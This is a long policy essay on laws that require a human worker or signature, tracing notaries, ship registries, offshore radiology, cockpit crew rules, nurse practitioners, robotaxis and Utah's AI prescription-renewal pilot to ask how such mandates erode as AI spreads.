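California passed its online notary law in 2023, but its notaries can't work online until the state builds the necessary technology. The state must finish by 1 January 2030 unless officials give notice that they need longer. Californians can already use online notaries from other states, because California recognises their work. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Notaries public* (2026) gives this as part of the reason for the law, as legislators worried that other states might protect Californians' data less well. A follow-up law, which CalMatters' *AB 1977* (2026) records as final on 18 September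 2026, adds a written exam for notaries renewing their commissions.

### A requirement without leverage

The National Notary Association points out that notaries haven't become obsolete, as some predicted. The average state's notary statute grew from 3,502 words in 2000 to 9,481 in 2025, largely because of rules for electronic work. In 2026, however, Maryland stopped requiring a notarized bill of sale for certain used vehicles, and Oklahoma exempted vehicle records that dealers and lenders submit electronically from notarization. Both changes removed notaries from routine paperwork but didn't affect their role in property deeds.

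Where the requirement survived, it usually took less of people's time and no longer tied them to one place. The same volume of work probably also takes fewer people, though nobody seems to have counted them. The American Land Title Association's page *Digital Closings* reports that one provider, NotaryCam, completed more than 154,000 online notarizations in 2024. At an assumed 20 minutes each, that was about 26 people's full-time work. With in-person appointments, assumed to take 90 minutes including travel, it would have taken about 116 people. The change is far from complete, since only 10 percent of US property closings were fully or partly digital in 2022.

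Notaries have had little bargaining power throughout. Most states cap their fees at $5 to $10 per act, and New York has kept its $2 limit since 1991. The National Notary Association explains that legislators hesitate to raise the caps because the law forces people, including those on low incomes, to buy the service. The legal requirement that guarantees demand for notaries therefore also gives states a reason to keep their fees low.

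Refusing wouldn't help notaries much either. About half the states let a notary decline a request for almost any reason, but the country has more than four million notaries, and many of them work for the banks and law offices that need their stamp. If one refuses, the employer can have another employee commissioned.

### Notaries who give legal advice

In much of continental Europe and Latin America, a notary is a highly trained lawyer who holds a public office. In Germany, buyers and sellers of land need a notary to record their contract. The notary normally drafts it, must advise both sides impartially, and reads it aloud to them before they sign. The state limits the number of notaries and sets their fees, which rise with the value of the transaction.

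These notaries have kept more control over how their work goes digital. A 2019 EU directive required member states to let people form companies entirely online. Germany complied in 2022 by moving the notary appointment to a video call, on a system run by the notaries' federal chamber. Land sales there still require an in-person meeting. France let notaries complete deeds remotely during the first months of the pandemic, but afterwards made this permanent only for powers of attorney.

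The notaries' monopoly has also survived a challenge under EU law. An Austrian had a Czech lawyer certify her signature for Austria's land register, and Austria rejected the certificate. In *Piringer* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that Austria could reserve this work for notaries to keep the register reliable.

Their success is probably due in part to the advice they give, which a video platform can't replace. They are also a small, organised profession, unlike US notaries, and the land registers depend on their work. These advantages come together, so it is hard to say which matters most. None guarantees the monopoly will last. In 2009 Portugal made the notary's deed optional for property sales and let lawyers authenticate the documents instead. Buyers still had to use a professional but had more to choose from.

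Louisiana, whose private law draws on French and Spanish models, has kept stricter signing requirements than most US states. Some transactions there require an "authentic act", which the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses. In May 2026 its legislature asked the state's law institute to draft a law letting notaries perform these acts online.

### Fraud and access

Supporters of online notarization argue that it leaves better evidence than paper does. A forger can put a stolen stamp on a false deed, and nobody at the county office will have seen who signed. Proof (2024), a company that sells online notarization, contends that criminals exploit paper this way. Proof has a commercial interest in that claim, but in the National Notary Association's *NNA and Notary officials discuss deed fraud, new laws and other issues* (2026), officials from several states also report more fraudulent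 deeds, many involving forged credentials or people posing as notaries. Requiring a notary does little to prevent fraud if the recorder can't tell whether a real one took part.

Video notarization is also vulnerable, because AI can now put another person's face on a caller in real time. In its analysis, the California committee questioned how long a video appearance can count as equivalent to a personal one. Reports of a rise in fraudulent deeds don't show which method is safer, because they don't compare fraud rates for paper and online notarizations.

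Online notarization helps people who are ill, abroad or far from a notary. But it requires a camera and a good connection, and young people and recent immigrants may lack the financial history that its identity questions rely on. Requiring a notary at all can also shut people out. Notaries have a formal role in witnessing absentee ballots in nine US jurisdictions, and conflicts between election law and notary law lead some notaries to turn voters away. New York's Senate voted in June 2026 to make hospitals and nursing homes provide free notaries on business days, which would improve access by requiring more human work.

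### Software that does the notary's checks

Alabama has responded to deepfakes by giving notaries more responsibility. Under a law in force since October 2026, a notary who notices that a remote signer's image appears artificially generated must refuse the request, according to the National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292*. The signer must also be in the United States. The title of the Alabama Legislature's *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026* also mentions a ban on remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions. A notary may be unable to spot a good deepfake by eye but could still be blamed for missing one.

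Other proposals would keep the notary and add technical checks. A Kansas bill introduced in February 2026 would require all notaries to use a biometric antifraud system. A presentation by NASS (2026) lists a second form of authentication for notarial acts among the options that a Uniform Law Commission committee considers viable. The presentation also recommends combining AI's efficiency with human oversight, and warns that AI could weaken the notary's personal judgement. That judgement matters most when the signer is who they claim to be but is under pressure. For example, facial recognition can confirm the identity of a woman signing away her house, but it can't detect whether her son has threatened her.

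Utah considered replacing the notary in some cases. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Electronic Records Amendments* (2026) would have let counties record a deed after "digital authentication", with the same effect as if a notary had certified the deed. Digital authentication is a technical check of the signer's identity and the document's integrity. The sponsor told senators that this check would replace remote notarization, according to *Senate Judiciary, Law Enforcement, and Criminal Justice Committee* (2026), notes by UASD, an association of local government districts. The bill doesn't mention AI, but an AI system could carry out such a check.

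The Utah Legislature dropped the clause on equal effect before passing the bill. Counties may now accept digitally authenticated records if the state archivist approves their system. But the law kept an older rule that a notarized document needs the electronic signature of someone authorised to notarize it, so most deeds in Utah probably still need a notary. Before adopting a system, a county must consult the state's title and escrow commission, the board that sets standards for county recorders, and other affected businesses, but the law doesn't name notaries among them.

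## Can the work move to where no human signature is required?

A rule about who must sign generally applies only in the place that made it, so people and companies can try to avoid it by having the work done elsewhere. Californians similarly already use online notaries from other states.

A company can do the work in a country that doesn't require a human signature and send the result back. This works only if the result can be sent across borders and someone at home can legally act on it. For example, an AI system overseas can draft a prescription for an American, but a US pharmacist can't legally fill it.

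Customers can also travel abroad for a service or use a foreign one online. Home law seldom punishes them for this, so they mainly need money for the trip or a good internet connection. Foreign services help less when customers need something official afterwards, such as a deed that the county will record.

A company can also stay where it is and describe its product as something the rule doesn't cover, if courts and regulators accept the description. SCHUFA failed when it described its credit scores as mere information for banks. The makers of will-writing software succeeded in Texas once the legislature exempted programs that carry a disclaimer. Sometimes the new description keeps a human in the work. US law exempts some software from review as a medical device if it advises clinicians who can independently check the basis for its advice. Software that gives patients the same advice doesn't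 qualify, so a company can avoid this review by selling to clinicians.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have been choosing their legal system for about a century. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, even if it never visits that state. This flag state sets the employment rules on board and issues a document stating the smallest crew the ship may sail with. In the 1920s, US owners began registering ships in Panama, partly to escape US labour law. Unions call registries that welcome foreign owners on easy terms "flags of convenience", while the industry calls them open registries. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag but doesn't define the term.

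Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands made up about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity at the start of 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, and To Vima reports that only 562 of them flew the Greek flag.

Seafarers from rich countries lost many of their jobs to cheaper crews, and threatening to strike gave them less leverage once owners could change flags. Since 1948 the International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned for union agreements on ships flying flags of convenience. Dockworkers, whom owners couldn't avoid by changing flags, have sometimes helped by refusing to handle ships without an agreement. The campaign has won agreements covering thousands of ships.

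Courts have limited this tactic. In 2003 the ferry company Viking Line wanted to move a ship on the Helsinki–Tallinn route from the Finnish to the Estonian flag and hire a cheaper crew. The Finnish union threatened to strike, and the federation asked its other members not to negotiate with Viking. The EU Court of Justice held in 2007 that such action restricts a company's freedom to set up in another member state. Unions may take it only to protect jobs or conditions that are under serious threat, and only if milder means would not be enough.

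Governments also used their control of ports to police foreign ships. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect these ships, share the results and detain dangerous vessels. Ships under flags with poor records now face more inspections, which take up their owners' time. The Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, added minimum standards for contracts, hours of rest, living quarters, medical care and the journey home. Countries that have ratified it must give ships from countries that haven't "no more favourable treatment", so their inspectors can apply the standards to those ships too. To escape the convention, an owner has to change flags and avoid the ports of more than 100 countries.

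The large open registries adapted. Liberia was the first country to ratify the convention, and Lloyd's List reports that it is on the white lists of both the European and the Asia-Pacific inspection schemes. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) describes a ranking by the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' body, in which the five largest open registries each have at most one bad mark on 19 criteria. But many tankers in the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil, have moved to small registries, some of them fake.

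Port inspections and the convention improved safety and living conditions but didn't bring the jobs back. Owners can still hire crews from anywhere, and the convention sets no binding international wage.

### Ships with nobody on board

Flag states have so far used experimental approvals and individual arrangements to allow autonomous ships, according to gCaptain. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping safety, adopted a common code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships. It has applied since 1 July 2026, but only as voluntary guidance. Member states expect to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

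The code keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times, but the master doesn't have to be on board. A large cargo ship carries roughly 20 people. If a flag state let one master on shore command 10 ships, the rule would keep one person essential, where the ships used to need about 200. The master's control centre might also be in a country where strikes are illegal.

Until the code becomes binding, a registry could try to attract owners by approving smaller crews than its rivals do. But its ships still have to enter ports, and a country that considers a ship unsafe can turn it away.

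### Reading scans from abroad

In the early 2000s many US hospitals began sending emergency scans overnight to places where it was daytime. NightHawk Radiology, founded in Idaho in 2001, had radiologists in Sydney and Zurich who held US licences. They needed them because US states generally treat medical care as happening where the patient is, so a radiologist in Sydney who reads a scan for a hospital in Ohio needs permission to practise in Ohio.

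This rule limits who can read the scan but not where they live. Payment rules do more to keep the work in the country. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, doesn't pay for services performed outside the United States, and its manual gives the example of a radiologist in India analysing an American patient's scan. Radiologists abroad therefore usually wrote preliminary reports, and a colleague in the United States reviewed the images in the morning and issued the final report.

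The technology would have allowed much more radiology work to move abroad. Singapore's public clinics sent X-rays to radiologists in Bangalore, where salaries were much lower. In *Offshoring Professional Services* (2010), Kyoung-Hee Yu and Frank Levy argue that the profession's control over training and licensing helped limit offshoring from the United States.

Keeping the signature in the country doesn't ensure that the signer looks at the scan. In 2011 a federal jury convicted an Atlanta radiologist of fraud. His company had sent hospitals tens of thousands of reports under his name that technicians had prepared and no physician had reviewed. AI makes such drafts even cheaper. Medicare's rule excludes a radiologist in India but not software in a US data centre, so a hospital can now get its overnight draft from within the country, though it still needs an American radiologist for the final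 report.

The European Union has the opposite rule for care across its internal borders. Its 2011 directive on patients' rights treats telemedicine as happening where the provider is established, so an Estonian physician who sees a French patient by video works under Estonian law. Pharmacies must generally accept prescriptions from other member states. But if one member state licensed AI physicians, the others probably wouldn't have to accept their prescriptions unless the EU changed the directive's definitions. The directive defines health care as a service by health professionals, and a cross-border prescription must come from a member of a regulated health profession.

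### AI clinics abroad

A clinic in Saudi Arabia became well known in 2025 as the first with an AI doctor, but a human doctor still has to approve the AI's decisions. The Shanghai company Synyi AI opened it that April with the Saudi hospital group Almoosa Health. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet to a system called Dr Hua, which asks follow-up questions and analyses X-rays and heart tracings that human staff help to collect. A licensed doctor then reviews and approves the treatment plan (Ata, *Inside Saudi Arabia’s AI doctor clinic*). EnterpriseAM reports that the trial had treated a few dozen patients, free of charge and with a doctor present, and that the company hoped for commercial approval within 18 months. That period has passed, apparently without an announcement.

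Other Gulf regulators want the industry but haven't given up physicians' control to attract it. Abu Dhabi has invited companies to use the emirate as a "living lab" for AI in health care (Al Hammadi, 2026, *Abu Dhabi positions itself as global 'living lab' for AI healthcare*). In October 2026 its health department published a framework for AI systems that perform clinical work. *DoH publishes AI Clinician Framework to guide responsible research* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) describes physician accountability as central to the framework. *Abu Dhabi Regulates Autonomous Clinical AI Deployment* (Yesil, 2026) adds that the framework requires physician oversight and a way to refer patients to a human. The Saudi food and drug regulator (SFDA) has refused to let a company market an AI device for predicting diabetes because the device didn't meet safety and efficacy standards.

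A trial abroad can still weaken a mandate at home. If Dr Hua treats thousands of patients safely, Synyi can show the results to regulators in stricter countries and ask why they require a physician's approval. The company would then benefit from moving even if no foreign patients used the clinic.

Inside the United States, a company might only have to cross a state line. The Cicero Institute's model bill contains a "sandbox reciprocity" clause, under which a company in good standing in another jurisdiction's similar sandbox could join the state's own by sending in an application. For companies that already have unrestricted permission elsewhere, the bill goes further. The state would have to license them, normally without the two-year trial, unless

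- the other state's framework is "materially less protective" of patients
- the company is not in good standing or faces disciplinary proceedings
- the company wants to do more than the other state allows.

If several states passed the bill, companies could apply first to the one with the most lenient regulator. The test of protectiveness compares the first state's regulatory framework with the second state's law, so a first state with identical rules might meet the test even if it seldom enforced them. The second state could still attach reasonable conditions to protect patients. Unlike flags of convenience, outside approvals would count only in states that had passed the law.

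### Do strict rules spread or erode?

If companies can choose among legal systems, governments may drop requirements to attract them, which critics call a race to the bottom. The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes the opposite process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Regulators in a large market set strict rules, and companies accept them in order to sell there. The companies then follow the same rules everywhere because keeping two versions of a product costs more. This happens only if, among other conditions, customers can't easily leave the market and the product is hard to split into versions.

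Article 2 of the EU AI Act is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by moving their software abroad. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used in the Union. Without this rule, a German bank could have a contractor abroad assess loan applications with software that had none of the oversight the Act requires. Regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a contractor with no European assets, so the rule should work best against companies that want to keep doing business in the EU. But the Act doesn't require the overseer to be in Europe. The contractor could comply by using trained staff in Manila, which would protect borrowers but give European workers no leverage.

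Mandatory signatures are also unlikely to spread the way Bradford describes. Most patients stay where they are, so a large country can insist on a signature for them. But software makes it easy to require approval in one country and skip it in another, and the company pays for each signature. Suppose a company handles 10 million cases a year, 2 million of them in a country that requires a $20 signature. Extending the signature to the other 8 million would cost $160 million a year. Logs and stop buttons cost little to extend once engineers have built them, so companies are more likely to adopt those parts of the EU's rules worldwide.

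Small markets have less power to insist on human sign-off. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, which promotes common standards, expects US states to adopt conflicting rules. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reports his warning that technology companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that smaller states are "not worth it". Companies could then stay away from a small state with a strict mandate, and its physicians would keep their position only as long as patients there accepted going without the service.

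### Work that stays and work that travels

Work on a person or a building is tied to a place, which protects local workers better than a rule about signatures does. But even surgery can be done from another country. In 2001 surgeons in New York used a remotely controlled robot to remove a gallbladder from a patient in Strasbourg, though a local team had to be in the operating theatre.

| Work | How easily it moves | What keeps a local person involved |
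|---|---|---|
| Surgery, nursing, physical examinations | Hard, though some patients travel | The patient's body |
| Construction and site inspection | Hard, though the design can come from anywhere | The site, and the building permit |
| Representation in court | Hard, though the drafting can move | The court's rules on who may appear |
| Reading scans | Easy | Licensing and payment rules |
| Contracts, advice and bookkeeping | Easy | Often nothing, unless a court or public office wants a signature |
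| Software code | Easy | Usually nothing |

Courts can also lose work if both sides of a dispute agree to settle it elsewhere. Companies often agree in their contracts to use private arbitration, and more than 170 countries generally enforce the results under a 1958 treaty. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing. The AI drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the award. If courts became willing to enforce awards that no human had approved, companies could agree in their contracts to have disputes decided without human judgement.

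## What became of earlier rules that required a human worker?

A company that can't move its work abroad can try to get the rule changed at home. Companies did this long before AI, when machines took over part of a job that a law or union contract reserved for a person. The airliner cockpit is the most useful example, because airlines removed the third crew member but have so far had to keep the second.

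### The flight engineer

In 1948, after a series of accidents, US regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The engineer sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. The pilots' and engineers' unions had asked for a third crew member. Most manufacturers opposed it, and airlines argued that the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields, no longer arose on domestic routes. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes the history of the job.

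The two unions later fought over who should occupy the third seat. In 1961 a federal board sided with the pilots at one airline, which led to labour disputes at others.

In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule for new types of aircraft and began to set crew size by workload. It certified the DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, then used its contracts to keep a third person in many 737s. The task force's chronology shows that arbitrators imposed the three-person crew at United Air Lines in 1970, although ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* states that Boeing required it, partly because of union policy. Other airlines followed United, then gradually dropped the third person. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 to keep the third person and gave in two years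 later.

When the FAA approved a larger DC-9 for a two-person crew in 1980, ALPA threatened a national walkout. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement averted the walkout on 2 March 1981, and President Reagan then appointed the task force. Its members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

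They also analysed 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Aircraft with three-person crews had 6.28 accidents per million departures, compared with 2.86 for two-person crews, but most of the gap came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. In the 74 accidents where investigators had named the crew as a cause or factor, the rates were 1.73 and 1.46, but two-person crews did worse per flight hour. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant.

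Some of the evidence favoured keeping the engineer. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. In 37 percent of the near collisions that three-person crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and they didn't record crew size directly.

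The task force concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe as three-person crews and that safety didn't justify a third crew member, even in the new Boeing 757 and 767. The accident data can't rule out a small benefit from a third crew member, because two-person and three-person crews flew different aircraft. But two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures by then, so a large benefit would probably have shown up.

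ALPA secured an inquiry by threatening to strike, but the findings went against it. The union had argued that safety required a third crew member and had conceded that this might change, so it had little ground for rejecting the result. It now says it accepted two-person crews once tests had proved them safe. The flight engineer's job disappeared gradually because airlines kept flying their older jets with engineers for many years.

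### The second pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots at the controls of every airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers want to relax this rule through "extended minimum-crew operations" (eMCO), in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A later step, single-pilot operations, would leave only one pilot on board. Airlines now carry three or four pilots on the longest flights so they can take turns resting. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported in 2023 that Airbus and Dassault were promoting eMCO, which would let airlines send only two pilots on some of those flights.

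EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which surveyed pilots and ran two experiments in flight simulators. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded in June 2025 that in some situations nobody could show eMCO to be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. They identified several problems:

- **Incapacitation.** In one simulation study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Sensors aren't yet as good, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired.
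- **Waking up.** Grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes after sleep. In the simulator, pilots woken by a problem found it hard to wait before helping.
- **Errors.** A pilot flying alone has nobody to check their decisions. One participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion and corrected it only after the other pilot came back.
- **Toilet breaks.** Healthy pilots need one about every two hours, but a solo stretch would last 120 to 150 minutes, and the pilot must stay strapped in.

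A companion report, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, gives US accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot landed safely each time. In charter flying and similar services, there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights.

The study left open the possibility that eMCO could be safe. It used current cockpits as its reference, and manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of some of the systems they plan to add. It also predicted no economic benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, which suggests that the saving depends on a second rule change.

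EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Aviacionline's *EASA Delays Decision on Reduced-Crew Operations to 2030*. It has since redirected the work towards "smart cockpits", but its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) listed even that task as on hold at the end of October 2025. EASA wants new cockpit technology to be proven first on flights with two pilots. This is cautious, but it also means pilots will help produce the evidence for or against replacing one of them. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation.

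Pilots' unions have campaigned against reduced-crew flights since June 2023 under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". Francis (2025), in *RCO Update*, an article for the pilots' union ALPA, reports that 190 members of the US House and 35 senators signed letters supporting the two-pilot standard. ALPA's president said there had been talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026, and credited the campaign with stalling progress toward that.

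In August 2025 the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted a paper to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* argues that eMCO is mainly a way to cut labour costs and that airlines should deal with fatigue through better schedules. It adds that new pilots learn from experienced ones by flying beside them. It also cites early research from the EASA project as showing more fatigue in the pilot left alone. The project's final report was more cautious, and said the study couldn't determine whether pilots would be better rested overall. Supporters of eMCO didn't submit a paper of their own.

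It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved, because the study gave EASA good reason to stop anyway. The unions did make the researchers less open about their work. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) reports that the subject was very sensitive, especially with unions and professional associations. EASA asked the project to stop updating its website, and the researchers stayed away from public conferences. There is no sign that this changed their findings.

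The United States tightened a related rule in September 2026, when the FAA withdrew an exemption that for about 40 years had let a single pilot fly some Cessna Citation business jets that normally need two. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The withdrawal affected roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Within a month, the head of the FAA supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

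### Trains, petrol, nurses and taxis

**Locomotive firemen.** Firemen tended the boiler on steam locomotives and had much less to do on diesels. A 1937 agreement between US railways and the firemen's union kept them in the cab anyway, and some states had laws that required full crews. A presidential commission recommended in 1962 that railways phase out firemen on freight and yard diesels. Congress imposed arbitration in 1963 to prevent a national strike, and the arbitrators let the railways eliminate about 90 percent of these jobs. Long-serving firemen could generally stay until they retired or left. The union kept fighting the cuts until a final settlement in 1972.

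Railways have since sought to run trains with only one person. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring two, while admitting that it had no reliable data showing whether two-person crews were safer. It withdrew the proposal in 2019. Support for a rule grew after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. In April 2024 the agency issued a rule requiring two people on most trains. The derailment was weak evidence for the rule, since that train had three people on board.

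Oregon banned drivers from pumping their own petrol in 1951, mainly citing the risk of fire. Self-service spread through most other states in the 1970s, but Oregon's voters rejected it in 1982. Many people liked staying in the car, and supporters of the ban pointed to jobs and the needs of disabled drivers. The state let rural stations offer self-service from 2016 and lifted the general ban in August 2023, after station owners complained that they couldn't find enough staff. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half their pumps and charge the same price at staffed and self-service pumps.

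**Supervision of nurse practitioners.** The first training programme for nurse practitioners opened in Colorado in 1965. Many states required a physician to supervise them or sign a collaboration agreement, for which some physicians charged a fee. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a sign-off mandate for AI, because the physician was responsible for someone else's work. The American Medical Association defended the rules, while nurses' groups argued that they worsened shortages of care, especially in rural areas. More than half the states, including Kansas in 2022, have dropped them, at least for experienced nurse practitioners.

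The evidence on whether nurse practitioners are as safe as physicians is mixed. A randomised trial by Mary Mundinger and colleagues, published in 2000, found that patients' health after six months was similar whether they saw a nurse practitioner or a physician. David Chan and Yiqun Chen later studied emergency departments for US veterans and found that patients of nurse practitioners stayed longer and had more preventable hospital admissions than patients of physicians.

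**Safety drivers in robotaxis.** From 2014 California required a trained driver in every self-driving car being tested. On 2 April 2018, two weeks after the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, new rules began letting companies apply to test without one. At that point no robotaxi had carried the public in California without a driver. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let its rival Waymo continue without drivers. The Teamsters, the main US truck drivers' union, backed bills to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Waymo's researchers have since compared 56.7 million driverless miles with the record of human drivers and found that its driverless cars had far fewer injury crashes.

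### What delayed repeal

The table compares the cases. Its entries on cost, unions and visibility are rough judgements, as are the dates when each worker became technically unnecessary.

| Worker the rule required | Evidence on safety | Cost of the worker | Strength of the union | Visibility of accidents | Years from technical redundancy to repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | No clear difference after 19 million two-person departures | High | Strong, but divided | Very high | 0 in law for new aircraft; about 16 until the task force settled the contract dispute |
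| Second pilot | Equal safety without one not shown | High | Strong and international | Very high | Not yet redundant; rule in force |
| Fireman on diesel freight trains | Commission found little need | High | Strong | High | About 25 |
| Second person on a train | Inconclusive | High | Strong | High | Redundancy disputed; federal rule since 2024 |
| Petrol attendant in Oregon | Long experience of self-service in other states | Low per sale | Weak | Low | About 50 |
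| Physician supervising a nurse practitioner | Mixed, with similar results in a large trial | Low to moderate | Strong professional lobby | Low | Over 50 in some states; rule remains in others |
| Safety driver in a robotaxi | Little when California changed its rule | High | Weak among safety drivers; Teamsters active on trucks | High | None; repeal came first |

Good evidence that the worker was unnecessary usually came before repeal, but repeal didn't follow quickly. Oregon could have followed its neighbours decades earlier and dropped its ban on self-service fuel. Attendants had little power of their own, so the ban probably lasted because voters liked it and each customer paid only a little for it. Worker shortages helped end both Oregon's ban and the required supervision of nurse practitioners. A mandate that requires many signers could create its own shortage and add to the pressure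 for repeal.

Strong unions seem to have done more to delay the loss of a job and protect existing members than to preserve the job permanently. The firemen's union delayed the loss by decades, and many of its members kept their posts until they left. The survival so far of the rule requiring a second pilot is poor evidence that unions can protect a worker whom technology has made unnecessary, because pilots still do things in the cockpit that machines can't yet do as well.

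In 1965 the FAA let airlines fly new jets with two-person crews, and those flights later supplied the data that defeated the case for a third crew member. Airlines can't build a similar record for single-pilot flights while the rule forbids them. A union that wants to keep a mandate therefore has good reason to oppose even small trials, although those trials might show that the worker is still needed.

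These cases are well-known, mostly American disputes that left a record, not a random sample. Rules that lapsed without a fight are missing, as are rules that nobody has tried to repeal. Other outcomes are also possible. US notaries, for example, kept their legal role but spend less time on each act. We can't tell whether cost, danger or union strength mattered most, because there are so few cases and the three are so closely linked.

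### How AI differs

Earlier changes were slow partly because machines lasted a long time. An airline that bought a jet with a flight engineer's seat might fly it for 25 years, which gave engineers time to retire or retrain as pilots. Hospital workers may have less time to adjust to AI, because a hospital can replace its software in a weekend.

Evidence about AI can also accumulate faster. Two-person crews took more than 14 years to make 19 million departures, while an AI service that handled a million cases a day would reach that number in 19 days. This would help a company seeking repeal only where errors show up quickly. A missed cancer may take years to come to light. By then the company may have replaced the software several times and can argue that the old results no longer apply.

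AI also affects many professions at once. A flight engineer who lost the job in 1985 could look for work in an economy that still needed people for almost everything else. If AI takes over law, accounting and medicine in the same decade, people who lose one profession will find it harder to enter another. They may also find more allies. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page by the transport workers' federation, tells other aviation workers that their jobs are next: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower." But professions also buy from and compete with each other. Lawyers might defend the requirement for their own signature and still want cheaper medical care, and pilots took the third cockpit seat from flight engineers before both groups lost it.

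In most of these cases, another person took over the work. Pilots absorbed the engineer's tasks, drivers filled their own tanks, and nurse practitioners treated patients without a physician's approval. Only the robotaxi rule removed the last person from the vehicle. ALPA remained powerful after 1981 because airlines still needed its members in the other two seats. If AI replaces the only person who signs, nobody will be left who can refuse to sign.

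## Who wants AI licensed to practise, and who opposes it?

Physicians who renew prescriptions may be the next to lose a legally required role. Utah has started a trial that could end with software renewing some prescriptions alone, and a policy group has written a bill that would let states license AI companies as health care providers. Such a licence would leave the medical practice act in place but give patients and hospitals a second lawful source of the same work, which in Emerson's terms would make them less dependent on physicians.

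### The Utah pilot

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relieve a company of state rules so that it can test an AI service. Its agreement with the start-up Doctronic covers prescription renewals, which those rules reserve for licensed practitioners. The state's professional licensing division is also a party. The agreement lasts 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) dates it to 6 January 2026, so it will expire in early January 2027 unless the state extends it.

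An AI prescription renewal in Utah costs $4, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Patients confirm their location and prove their identity, and the system retrieves their past prescriptions. The AI can then renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has prescribed it before, and it can pass uncertain cases to a physician. The system covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

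The agreement plans to withdraw physicians in three phases:

1. A physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Physicians still review every renewal, but only afterwards.
3. Physicians review a sample of about 10 percent.

Sources differ on how long the first phase lasts. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, says it covers the first 250 patients, and the second phase covers the next 1,000. MedBound Times says the first phase covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would mean 5,000 reviews if the list had 20 classes (an assumed number). The state's memorandum doesn't give a figure.

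Tanner reported in November 2026, ten months into a 12-month agreement, that the Doctronic pilot was still in its initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every renewal request. Early coverage had given many readers the impression that no doctor was involved. HIT Consultant reported that the AI could "independently evaluate and authorize" routine refills, and Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* called the pilot the first test of AI as an autonomous clinical decision-maker. Both described how the pilot is meant to work eventually.

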